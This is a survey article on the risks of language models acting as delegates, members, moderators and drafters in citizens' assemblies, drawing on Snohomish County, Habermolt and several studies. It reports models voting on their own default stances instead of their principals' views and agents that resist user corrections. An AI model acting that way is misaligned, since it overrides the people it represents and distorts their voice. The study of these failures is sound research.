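# Risks of letting language models speak as delegates in deliberative assemblies

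## Deliberative assemblies and the roles a language model can take in them

A mini-public is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot to mirror a population, that meets to deliberate on a public question. To deliberate, members exchange arguments and evidence and reconsider their own views in light of them. The best-known kind is the citizens' assembly, a large mini-public that hears evidence over several days and issues recommendations, usually to a government. In a Deliberative Poll, organisers survey the members before and after expert panels and moderated small-group discussion, and the members need not agree on anything. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook for public bodies, counts 733 such processes between 1986 and October 2023, on subjects that include abortion, same-sex marriage, town planning and climate change.

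Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do many of the jobs that people do in deliberative assemblies, including speaking. How much a model could sway the result depends on which job it has.

### One assembly from start to finish

In spring 2026 Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, held an assembly on how its own government should use AI. The non-profit Civic Genius ran it with funding from five foundations. According to Barrett and Greene, Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters to addresses from the voter file and tax records, then delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers to reach people without a permanent address. From those who answered, it picked 40 residents who together resembled the county in age, gender, race and other traits. Of these, 29 met, according to *Snohomish County looks to its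 residents for AI policy* (2026), a public radio report by KNKX. They included a retired engineer, a social worker, a teacher and a police officer in training. Each received $500, and the organisers provided childcare.

The members met on three weekends. The first opened with expert hearings, which continued throughout the assembly. Speakers included law and IT professors, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway. No county employees spoke, because the county executive kept its staff away to protect the independence of the process. Several members objected that they could not question the people they were writing policy for. Small groups then went through a list of the AI tools the county already used, including one that suggests questions for 911 operators to ask callers.

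On the second weekend, members acted out scenes, such as a heart attack victim pleading with an obtuse automated operator. They also began drafting proposals, which they posted on the classroom walls for others to comment on with notes. One group wanted the county to stop using any AI system with an audited error rate above 15%; some members preferred 5%. The moderators kept the discussion to matters the county controls. Jessica Rhodes, a member who wanted more time for the environmental effects of data centres, told KNKX that the moderators had been "very dismissive". She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some discussion the moderators agreed to include these in an appendix.

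On the last day, the members voted anonymously on their phones. A recommendation needed 80% support to pass, and 35 of more than 50 did, after over 1,000 hours of collective work according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Proposals that won more than half the votes but less than 80% still went into the final report, labeled "broad support". The report is advisory, because the county council had resolved to support the process and formally receive the recommendations but had not promised to adopt them, as the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* explains.

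### What an assembly is meant to deliver, and at what cost

Organisers hope that deliberative assemblies will produce opinions that people have thought through, a range of views that ordinary politics misses, and a result that outsiders can accept as legitimate. The theory behind the last of these is that a collective decision gets its legitimacy from the quality of the reasoning that led to it. According to Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, this requires that members have relevant information and a roughly equal chance to speak and be heard, that they aim at the common good, and that others can trace the outcome back to the discussion.

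Some members of the Snohomish County assembly appeared to form more considered opinions. A software engineer who used AI every day said the other members had made him think about its social effects, and a self-described Luddite came to see its value for translation. Assemblies are meant to produce this kind of change, though the evidence here comes from remarks to a reporter rather than measurements.

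Deliberation is slow and expensive, and it reaches few people. Small-group discussion gets worse as groups grow, so organisers usually divide members into groups of six to eight, each of which needs a moderator. Written consultations admit far more people but leave staff with a lot of text to read. A British government consultation with 30,000 responses occupies 25 analysts for three months. This estimate and the usual group size both come from *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The workload explains most of the appeal of language models. Software that could moderate any number of groups, or read any number of submissions, would seem to let organisers involve many people without giving up depth.

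Weinberg, however, finds no established international standard or certification for AI tools in public deliberation, and doubts that most public bodies have the staff to check what they buy. Using AI may also discourage people from taking part. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, cites a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Respondents were judging the idea rather than the output of an actual system, so experience with one might make them more or less willing to take part.

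### Five roles for a language model

In 2024, McKinney published a map of eleven possible uses, which the OECD builds on. During planning, a model could sort the public's suggestions for the agenda. While members learn, it could simplify their reading, help them think of questions for the speakers, and answer questions itself. During discussion, it could moderate, measure the quality of the discussion, play devil's advocate, combine the results of many small groups, and propose consensus statements. Afterwards, it could explain the outcome to the public. It could also translate at every stage. The map does not include speaking for an absent person. If we add that use and leave out translation, the uses fall into five roles.

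An AI delegate speaks, ranks or votes on behalf of a particular person or group, called its principal. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user's agent writes opinions and ranks proposals while the user is away.

A model can also sit as a member that speaks for itself. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) reports a trial of this role outside any assembly, in which people discussed ethical questions in groups that included language-model peers. Participants rated the human peers significantly higher than the models on all three dimensions measured. They had expected the models to argue back, but the models agreed with nearly everything, whatever their persona. Some participants, however, found a model's objections easier to take than a person's. There is little evidence on this role. *Who Does What?* (2026), a survey of the jobs people give language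 models in decision-making, notes that most studies of group dynamics look at models talking to one another.

A model can serve as a source of information, answering members' questions when no expert is in the room. Researchers at the University of Wuppertal built such a chatbot for a mini-public in Germany, for use during both learning and discussion.

A moderator divides speaking time and keeps the discussion moving. In 2021 the Chilean Senate and its partners brought 514 people together online for three days to discuss pensions and healthcare. An automated moderator named Alice evened out speaking time and encouraged quiet members to speak. Alice predates the current generation of language models and had a narrow role.

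A language model can act as a drafter, writing down what the group thinks. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, an experimental AI mediator, writes a group statement from members' individual opinions and revises it in response to their criticism. In Derry/Londonderry in April 2025, the moderators of a three-day community dialogue used a more limited tool, which transcribed the conversations and prepared draft reports.

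In 2026, public bodies and civic groups already use AI to inform participants, moderate discussions and draft texts. AI delegates and artificial members are still limited to experiments and proposals. The OECD collected 50 cases from 22 countries and found that the most common tools translate, answer queries and sort public comments. It treats agents that citizens own and send to speak for them as a future possibility. Its cases are not a representative sample, and private experiments such as Habermolt move faster than governments do.

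### Delegates and trustees

In political theory, "delegate" has a stricter meaning. A delegate carries instructions from constituents and acts as they would, while a trustee uses judgment about what is best for them. Edmund Burke made the classic case for the trustee in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who gives up his own judgment to their opinion betrays them.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested what the difference does to a language model. They generated profiles of 100 fictional Americans and had four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, now well out of date, vote on policy proposals for each one. In the delegate condition the model predicted the person's vote from the profile. In the trustee condition it estimated how each outcome would serve the person. One version asked for a score from 0 to 100 in each of six five-year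 periods, for a "yes" and for a "no", and combined the scores as

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The option with the larger total got the vote. The number α lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more the distant future counts.

The researchers also asked each model for its own default stance, without giving it a voter profile. On proposals that divide experts, models voting as trustees with a heavy weight on the long term moved towards that default. Agreement with it rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The shift was largest for Republican and low-income profiles, whose views already matched the models' defaults least well on many contested questions. On subjects where experts largely agree, such as cutting carbon emissions, the same shift brought votes closer to the experts'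 views. The percentages come from old models and invented voters, but they show that a model can draw on its own default stance when it stops copying the person's views.

A delegate in an assembly soon runs out of instructions. Suppose a Snohomish resident had sent an AI delegate and told it only that she distrusts AI in emergency services. On the second weekend, the assembly discusses whether an error rate of 5% or 15% should shut a system down, a question she has never discussed. The delegate can abstain or go back and ask her. If it answers instead, it is using its own judgment about what she would want or what would be good for her, which makes it a trustee.

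Predicting a person's answer is arguably still a way of copying her, and Fulay and colleagues class prediction from a profile as delegation. This holds when the record of her views is detailed and the new question is close to an old one. When the record is thinner, there is less of her to copy, and nobody can check the result against an instruction she never gave. On Habermolt, the agent decides whether its stored notes on the user are sufficient for a topic. If it decides they are, it writes the opinion without contacting the user, who may not know that the debate exists.

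Better notes would reduce this problem but not remove it. Members of an assembly are supposed to change their minds when they hear good reasons, but a delegate with fixed instructions can only repeat those instructions. A delegate that responds to arguments has to decide how its principal would have responded, and no interview held beforehand can settle that.

### Undue influence

Deliberation in an assembly can change members' opinions without improving them. *Change for the Better* points out that the usual case for deliberation tacitly assumes that opinions change because members give each other reasons. If opinions change through social power or conformity instead, deliberation magnifies the inequalities that members bring to the assembly.

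Researchers who study Deliberative Polls have a concept that separates the two. A person's full-consideration attitude is the view that he or she would hold with unlimited information and reflection, and by definition it is the view that best fits that person's own values and interests. Put attitudes on a scale from 0 (wholly against) to 1 (wholly in favour). If A is the view a member holds now and A* is her full-consideration attitude, then

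1 − |A − A*|

measures how well the present view suits her. Say that A* is 0.5 and she arrives at 0.4, a score of 0.9. A fluent speaker talks her up to 0.8. Her score drops to 0.7, though she may well go home feeling better informed. Had the same speech left her at 0.5, it would have done her a service. Members with different values can have different full-consideration attitudes, so a group that still disagrees at the end has not necessarily failed.

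Undue influence is a shift in a group's opinion caused by a speaker's position, fluency or control of the process rather than by reasons the members would accept after full consideration.

Nobody can observe a full-consideration attitude, so researchers rely on proxies. They check whether a group's average moved towards the initial view of its better-educated or richer members (domination), whether the spread of views shrank (homogenization), or whether members learned facts. All of these can mislead. The better-educated members may have had the better argument, and views may converge because everybody learned the same facts. Researchers could record a language model's default stance beforehand, as Fulay and colleagues did, and see whether the group drifts towards it. But in that study the models' default on carbon emissions and vaccination was also the expert view, so drift towards it might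 be exactly what full consideration would produce.

The proxies also say little about how the movement came about, and that differs with the job a model holds.

| Role | Who did the job in Snohomish County | Route by which a model could move the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate | Nobody; absent residents had no voice | Misstating the principal's view, or filling gaps with the same default for many principals at once |
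| Member | The 29 residents | Persuading the others, or making one side look more popular than it is |
| Source of information | Invited speakers | Choosing which facts and options members hear about |
| Moderator | Civic Genius's facilitators | Deciding who speaks, for how long, and what is off the subject |
| Drafter | The members, on the classroom walls | Choosing the words that members vote on and which objections survive |

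A small shift in votes can change whether a proposal passes. One Snohomish proposal, that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments, won 79% of the vote and missed the threshold. If all 29 members voted, 23 supported it, and one more vote would have passed it. For each role, the question is how a model could have gained the proposal that vote or lost it another.

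## How a model is made to speak for a person, and how faithfully it does so

On Habermolt, the website for AI delegates, an agent interviews the user, stores notes, writes an opinion and ranks statements that the group might adopt. The user can then correct the agent's work. Low and colleagues, who built the site, published the agents' prompts and an analysis of its first 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, so outsiders can see at which of these steps a user's view might change.

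### From interview to opinion

The interview prompt instructs the agent to chat naturally, ask one question at a time and save whatever the user reveals about their values in a free-text memory, which the agent takes into every later debate. The agent's choice of questions affects the result before any debate begins. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, written by two of the site's builders, describes a parent who is asked about banning social media for under-15s. The parent moves towards a ban when asked about children's mental health online, but away from one when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

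The agent joins open debates on its own at intervals the user sets and writes an opinion of two to four sentences from memory. The prompt requires a clear claim in the first sentence, the strongest reason in the second, and no hedges such as "however". If the notes give no clear signal, the agent is supposed to write that it has no clear position. Users can also send the agent to a particular debate, in which case it first interviews them on the topic.

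Low and colleagues compared the opinions within each debate by cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are in meaning and gives identical texts a score of 1. Opinions that agents wrote on their own had a mean similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed a topic interview. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all the agents had substantial notes on their users. Opinions from agents with more notes were, if anything, slightly more alike. Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, had a mean similarity of 0.747.

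The most likely explanation is that a model given nothing specific about its user writes what it would write for anybody. But similarity between opinions is a poor measure of fidelity, because users who agree with each other should have similar opinions, and an agent could write something highly distinctive that its user rejects. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people willing to sit through one may already have had more distinctive views. Requiring a claim in the first sentence may also explain some of the identical openings. A direct test of fidelity would show users both kinds of opinion and ask which they would sign.

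### From opinions to a group statement

Any agent can propose a statement as common ground. Every agent then ranks all the proposals, and the site picks a winner by the Schulze method, which compares proposals two at a time and can deal with majorities that run in a circle. Suppose nine agents rank three statements:

| Number of agents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
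| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so each statement loses to one of the others. The Schulze method compares chains of victories, where each chain is only as strong as its weakest victory. The chain from A to C through B has victories of 6 and 7, so its strength is 6. C's direct victory over A has a strength of 5, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, and therefore wins, because its direct victory over B has a strength of 6, while B's chain back to A through C has a strength of 5.

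One bad ranking can change the winner. If one of the four agents whose users prefer A misreads its user and submits B, C, A, then A's lead over B falls to 5 to 4 and C's lead over A rises to 6 to 3. B's chain to A now has a strength of 6, against 5 for A's chain to B, so B wins. The site's software also places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking, and until the agents next run, that placement reflects nobody's view.

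A winning statement may still be of little use. Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's method with nine others on ten debates. Two language models judged how representative each statement was, meaning how often it fitted an agent's opinion and notes better than a baseline statement that a single model had written from all the opinions. They also scored how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy.

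| Method | Representative (GPT judge) | Representative (Claude judge) | Actionable (GPT judge) | Actionable (Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's agents propose and rank | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One model writes, with instructions to be specific | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| One model writes (baseline) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Low and colleagues conclude that representativeness and specificity trade off. A statement that suits everyone stays close to what they already agree on, and naming an institution and a deadline will lose someone's support. Habermolt's winning statements scored around 2 for specificity, the level of "AI systems should be transparent and accountable", which gives a government little to act on. The size of the trade-off is less certain because the judges disagreed. The Claude judge rated the specific statements nearly as representative as Habermolt's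 own. Both judges also worked from opinions and notes that agents had written, so a statement could score well by matching an agent's misunderstanding of its user.

### The correction problem

Users are supposed to catch such errors. They can edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking and any statement their agent proposed. A weekly email also shows them the action that a language model rates most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, 8 revised an opinion.

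The other 83 may have been content, or they may never have checked their agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation article favours the second explanation, since people have little reason to check an agent when the debate will change nothing. Users might check more carefully if the result were binding, but Habermolt cannot show whether they would.

Low and colleagues found only 12 exchanges in which users told their agents what was wrong, about half of them after a reminder email. Some users weakened a claim, changing the description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others wanted the agent to mention a second option alongside the one it had chosen. One complained, "I don't even know what this is saying." The prompt bans hedging and two-sided answers, so the first two kinds of complaint are unsurprising. The designers wanted to stop agents from producing bland summaries, but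 the ban seems to have made some users sound more certain than they were.

Asking the agent to rewrite the text did not always work. One user objected that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the point but still concluded in favour of world government, and the user gave up. Even a successful correction affects only future debates. If an agent has joined twenty debates based on a mistaken note, the user has to find and fix each contribution by hand, so more active agents create more repair work. The site also has no way to distinguish corrections of errors from changes of mind.

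### What faithful representation would mean

An agent could fail its user in a way that no edit to its opinions would reveal. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that the test of a delegate is the group's decision: it should lead to the collective outcome that its principal would have produced. Copying the person's words is too strict a standard, because much of anyone's phrasing has no effect on the result. It is also too lax, because small differences can add up over several rounds of discussion. In simplified form, their measure of a delegate's error is

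error = max |E[Q(ω*)] − E[Q(ω̃)]|

Here ω* is the outcome when people act for themselves, and ω̃ is the outcome when delegates stand in for them. Q scores how well an outcome suits each participant, and E averages over the ways the discussion might go. The maximum is over a range of decision procedures and ways of scoring, so the delegate has to do well even in the worst case.

A delegate tested with only one procedure and one group can misstate its principal's views and still pass. In the Schulze example, three people prefer statement B and like statement A least. A wins whether the delegate for one of them reports her view correctly or ranks A first. The worst-case requirement is meant to catch such misreporting, which would matter in a closer contest.

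The opposite failure, in which a delegate states a person's views accurately but votes differently than she would have, is harder to catch. The Snohomish County proposal to use AI as a tool for employees fell one vote short. Suppose one of its opponents had stayed home and sent a delegate that gave her reasons exactly as she would have and voted no. If another member's answer to her objection would have persuaded her had she attended, her vote would have passed the proposal, and the delegate produced the wrong outcome.

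Jarrett and colleagues tested their standard on data from groups of three to five people in Britain who had used the AI mediator behind the Habermas Machine research. They trained two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to criticise the mediator's draft statement in a person's place, then tested them on 462 people who were not in the training data. When models without this training replaced participants' own criticisms, the revised statements suited participants significantly less well, but the trained models caused little or no loss. These scores were another model's estimates of each participant's agreement, not the participants' own ratings.

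When a delegate replaced only one member of a group, its quality made little difference to the revised statement, as judged by a language model. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tended to disregard criticisms that differed from the rest. One participant, for example, accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model wrote only that the draft "captures the nuances of the issue well", while the larger one included the warning. If the mediator ignores lone objections, both models might seem adequate, and so might a delegate that never objects to anything. Jarrett and colleagues recommend using such delegates to simulate and improve procedures, and explicitly not to replace human accountability in decisions.

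### Predicting a person's answers

Most tests have a model predict how a person would answer a question, which is easier than speaking for that person. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) used 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians made between pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential election. Models trained on half of the participants predicted the choices of the other half from traits such as age, education and political orientation. The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 77% of the time and the next three about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the models were more accurate than a rule that assumes people always choose the policies of the candidate on their political side. All of them predicted liberals better than conservatives, and graduates better than people without a degree.

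These models are long out of date, and they had information only about the kind of person they were answering for. Researchers have since used much richer records to build "digital twins", models that answer as one particular person. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) cites a benchmark from Park and colleagues, whose twins drew on two-hour interviews and surveys. The twins matched people's answers to a standard American social survey 72.8% of the time. When the people answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that another set of twins, built from more than 500 answers per person, reached 71.7% accuracy, or about 88% of people's own consistency.

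Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) show in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that information about the person may contribute little to such figures, which make twins look nearly as reliable as their originals. They ran 19 new studies with people from the 500-answer dataset, covering 164 outcomes in areas from politics to shopping, and put the same questions to the twins. They divided the average gap between the twin's and the person's answers by the length of the scale, and defined accuracy as 1 minus the result. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

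| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

A model that gives a typical answer for everybody scores well on accuracy, because most people are fairly typical on most questions. Correlation shows whether the model can tell people apart, and the long record raised it, but only to 0.20. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar result for personality questionnaires, where the answers of many models with low average error stayed close to guesses about the population. This is a serious weakness in a delegate. A person gains little from a delegate that is right about her only where she agrees with most people, since others in the room will probably say those things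 anyway.

Asking people about the topic itself seems to help. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, interviewed 90 people by voice about the minimum wage and about hiring foreign workers, then had a model predict their stances on one proposal in each area. The model was right 82% of the time on average. The interviews covered the same subjects as the proposals, so the result does not show how well the model would predict views on subjects the interviews left out.

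### Responding to an argument

A real assembly gives people reasons to change their answers. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang, Min and colleagues (*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, 2026) built 498 agents from respondents' records and ran them through a similar process on six recent models. Among the real members who took a side, 57% wanted to resume construction at the start and 59% at the end. The agents' initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After discussion, a majority of agents favored stopping construction on all six models.

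The agents' changes of mind also had little to do with the discussion. When Jang and colleagues had each agent talk only to itself, the final results differed from those of the group discussions by at most nine percentage points. In a separate test, an argument changed fewer agents' minds when it was labeled as another participant's than when it had no label. When it was labeled as the agent's own earlier argument, between 81% and 93% switched sides. Telling agents their respondent's real initial answer brought the totals closer to the real ones, but mostly because the agents stuck to the side they were told.

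Each agent knew only five facts about its respondent, and the discussion was much less extensive than the real three-day event. A delegate built from a good interview might do better. Still, these agents kept a position if they were given one and otherwise changed their views for reasons unrelated to what the others said, neither of which is how a member of an assembly is supposed to behave.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had people judge AI delegates that spoke for them. An agent asked each of 746 Americans three questions, then joined four other agents on that person's behalf to divide a budget among priorities for AI policy. Each participant also spoke for themselves in a discussion with four agents, and gave their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10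 for speaking for themselves, 6.9 for the delegate and 6.1 for the single AI. They found the delegate about as fair as speaking for themselves, and generally agreed that it had represented them accurately. Some disagreed, and one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled."

These ratings come from the people represented, so they are better evidence than a language model's scores. But the task was brief and its result had no consequences. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that the task was too simple to show whether the group outcomes had changed. A person may also be satisfied with a delegate that states her view correctly but gets her less than her share of influence.

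The same researchers measured influence in thousands of discussions among agents with invented principals. In a run that used only Google's Gemini models, an agent's participation brought the group's budget 6.2 percentage points closer to its principal's own budget, compared with groups that did not include that principal. Telling the agent to state its preferences as numbers added about 2.5 points. Speaking last in each round instead of first added 1.8, and every ten extra words per message added 0.4. Less cooperative agents also had more influence. When the agents ran on models from different companies, those using Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those using Mistral Large the least. Two people with identical views and equally accurate delegates could therefore have different amounts of influence because one wrote better instructions or had a better model.

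### Speaking for absent groups

Some delegates speak for people whom nobody has interviewed. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) tested this at a three-day assembly of 19 students on making their campus more sustainable. The students had volunteered and already cared about the subject, and the assembly included no staff or local residents. A language model used the conversation to invent three people whom the decisions might affect, such as the owner of a small local business. It gave each of them a life story, objections to what the students had said, and a question for the expert panel.

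The students agreed most strongly that the tool had prompted them to discuss missing perspectives. They were least impressed by its questions, which some found too general. Even so, the tool appears to have influenced the agenda, since two groups asked the experts about the effects on small businesses. One student warned that it could end up "acting as a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices".

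Fulay and Roy did not ask any business owners whether the invented business owner spoke for them. An individual can at least read what her agent wrote and object, but a group cannot do this if it does not know it has a delegate, and people in the group may disagree with each other. In Snohomish County, a model could have played one of the missing county employees, such as a 911 operator, and raised plausible worries about the call software. But it could not have told the members how the software performed in that call centre, which is what they needed an employee for.

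Real records give such a model more to work from. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) built agents for individual Swiss lawmakers from their legislative records, then combined the agents by party to see whether they would express a wider range of views than the party's official communications. In *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes*, Veri proposes to model ways of reasoning instead of people, using profiles of how members argued in real citizens' assemblies and testing whether a language model can reproduce each pattern. This lets researchers check the model against what members said. However, profiles drawn from past assemblies may miss the people who never get into one, and Veri's abstract describes the aims and method but gives no results.

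### A delegate or an empty seat

The case for AI delegates is that few people get a seat in an assembly at all. The Cooperative AI Foundation article presents delegates as a way to include people in decisions they have been shut out of because bringing them together costs too much, such as a tenants' committee voting on a rent increase. A delegate built on three questions looks poor beside a well-run assembly, but most residents would otherwise have no say. Human representatives also forget things and misread people, and none of these experiments compared an AI delegate with a human one, so nobody knows which is more faithful. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants whether they would prefer a delegate or a direct discussion with other people, they split evenly.

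How faithful a delegate has to be depends on what it does. If it raises an argument that the members had missed, they can weigh it on its merits, even if the absent person would have put it differently. Agora avoids invented speech by having its model pick clips from a person's interview and play them in that person's own voice. The model could still choose misleading clips, but anyone could check them against the full recording. Voting is riskier because a mistaken delegate votes against the wishes of the person it represents. In a close decision, that leaves the person worse off than if they had sent nobody and cast no vote.

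## Loss of diversity when models deliberate

A delegate that misreads its principal harms one person, but if many delegates run on the same few models, they may all misread their principals in the same direction. The assembly would then lose the variety of starting points it was set up to provide.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore famously argued in 2013 that a varied group can find better answers than a group of abler people who think alike, because people who think alike tend to get stuck at the same point and overlook the same things. Nobody knows in advance which way of thinking a question will need, so Landemore favours choosing members by lot. Her argument assumes that some answers are better than others. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, extends it to questions with no correct answer, where deliberation consists of bringing different considerations together and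 a group that agrees from the start has few to combine.

### Counting independent voices

Suppose that each delegate reports its principal's view with some error. The errors all have the same variance, σ², and any two of them have the correlation ρ. The average of n reports then has an error variance of

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent reports would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent voices the n delegates are worth:

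m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

One hundred delegates count as about 3.3 independent voices if their correlation is 0.3, and about 17 if it is 0.05. Adding more delegates hardly helps. A million delegates with a correlation of 0.3 would still count as about 3.3, because the number of independent voices can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

In Snohomish County, 11 of the 40 selected residents did not take part in the assembly. Suppose each had sent a delegate, and all 29 members had voted on the proposal to use AI as a tool for employees. The proposal would have needed 32 of the 40 votes, so 9 of the 11 delegates would have had to join the 23 members who supported it. If the delegates' errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel out. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the 11 delegates would count as fewer than three independent voters, and a slight lean in the model they shared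 could decide the result.

The correlation ρ is different from the text similarity that Habermolt's builders reported. Two delegates can write nearly identical opinions and both be right because their principals agree, while delegates who write very different opinions can both understate how strongly their principals feel. To estimate ρ, researchers would have to collect the principals' answers, subtract them from the delegates' answers and correlate the differences. Habermolt's data do not allow this, so 0.3 and 0.05 are only illustrations. People also make correlated errors, for instance when they all follow the same news, so AI delegates should be compared with a human group whose ρ is above zero.

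### The Deliberative Reason Index

A drop in disagreement does not show whether a group has reasoned well or merely conformed. Some researchers therefore look for meta-consensus, a shared understanding of which considerations matter and how they bear on the options, whether or not members agree on the conclusion. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) measured it in *How Deliberation Happens* with the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which shows how closely two members' level of agreement on the considerations matches their level of agreement on the policies, across the group.

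One of the cases Niemeyer and colleagues studied was a 12-person citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. Jurors rated statements, such as the claim that erosion from the track was permanently damaging coral reefs, and ranked five options, from paving the road to closing it. At the start, they agreed about the statements far more than their rankings suggested, which the researchers attributed to misleading claims from both environmental and development interests. The group's DRI rose from −0.07 before deliberation to 0.49 afterwards.

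To calculate the index, researchers take every pair of members and work out two correlations, one between their ratings of the considerations (C) and one between their rankings of the policies (P). Both are Spearman correlations, which compare rank orders and run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The gap between the two correlations shows how inconsistent the pair is. In Flechtner's version, with N pairs,

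DRI = 1 − (2/N) × Σ |r(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − r(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|

A group of three people has three pairs:

| Pair | Correlation on considerations | Correlation on policies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Ana and Cleo | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ben and Cleo | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

The gaps add up to 0.6, so the DRI is 1 − (2/3) × 0.6 = 0.6. Ben and Cleo disagree about nearly everything, but they help the score because their disagreement over policy matches the one over the considerations. Ana and Ben lower it because they see the issue similarly but want different policies.

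Flechtner gives the range of the index as −1 to 1, but the printed formula can produce lower scores. Two people who agree completely on the considerations but rank the policies in opposite orders have a gap of 2, which gives 1 − 2 × 2 = −3. Niemeyer and colleagues state no such limits, but say that scores usually fall between 0 and 1, with random answers scoring near 0 and negative scores possible. They also measure each pair's perpendicular distance from the line of perfect consistency, which is smaller than the gap by a factor of √2, so scores from the two papers may not be on the same scale.

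If five agents all give the same answers, every correlation is 1, every gap is 0 and the DRI is 1, a perfect score. The index is therefore informative about deliberation only if the members differ. Flechtner measures how much they differ separately, by treating each member's survey answers as a point in a space with one dimension per question and taking the average distance between pairs of points.

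### Groups of five models on assembly topics

Flechtner had groups of five agents discuss 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, including climate policy, healthcare and a bridge in the Australian city of Fremantle. Each agent filled in a survey, spoke once in each of two rounds, and then filled in the survey again. One version of the prompt only told the agents to deliberate, while another added norms such as giving reasons and not rushing to consensus. In a control condition, the agents answered the survey twice without any discussion. Flechtner ran every combination of topic, condition and model configuration five times. With 11 model configurations, this made 1,980 runs.

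The models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, some run both with and without extended reasoning, plus two mixtures of model families. All date from around the end of 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models.

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discourse (0 to 4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Rise in DRI | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Spread of views before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 |
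| Spread of views after discussion | 17.6 | 6.8 |

The figures for DRI and spread come from the prompt with norms. The models scored about as well as participants in a Europe-wide Deliberative Poll on AQuA, a program that rates the quality of discourse, including justification and respect. But speakers can score well on such qualities without listening to each other. Jang and colleagues found that speeches by agents talking only to themselves scored at least as well for justification, respect and concern for the common good as speeches by agents talking to each other.

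DRI rose most on the Fremantle bridge, by about 0.24. It fell on healthcare reform in Switzerland and on a policy towards begging in Uppsala, Sweden. Flechtner concludes that models do better on concrete local questions than on contested moral ones. This is plausible, but it rests on 12 topics, and no single topic's result is statistically significant after correction for the number of topics tested.

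The average gain is uncertain as well. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, which presents the same runs as a benchmark, calls it "small but reliable", with a p-value of 0.005. Flechtner's later paper gives 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons. That test reshuffles the conditions within each of the 12 topics, so it supports an average gain across these topics. When Flechtner resampled the topics to account for how results might differ with another 12, the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.004 to 0.076, which includes zero.

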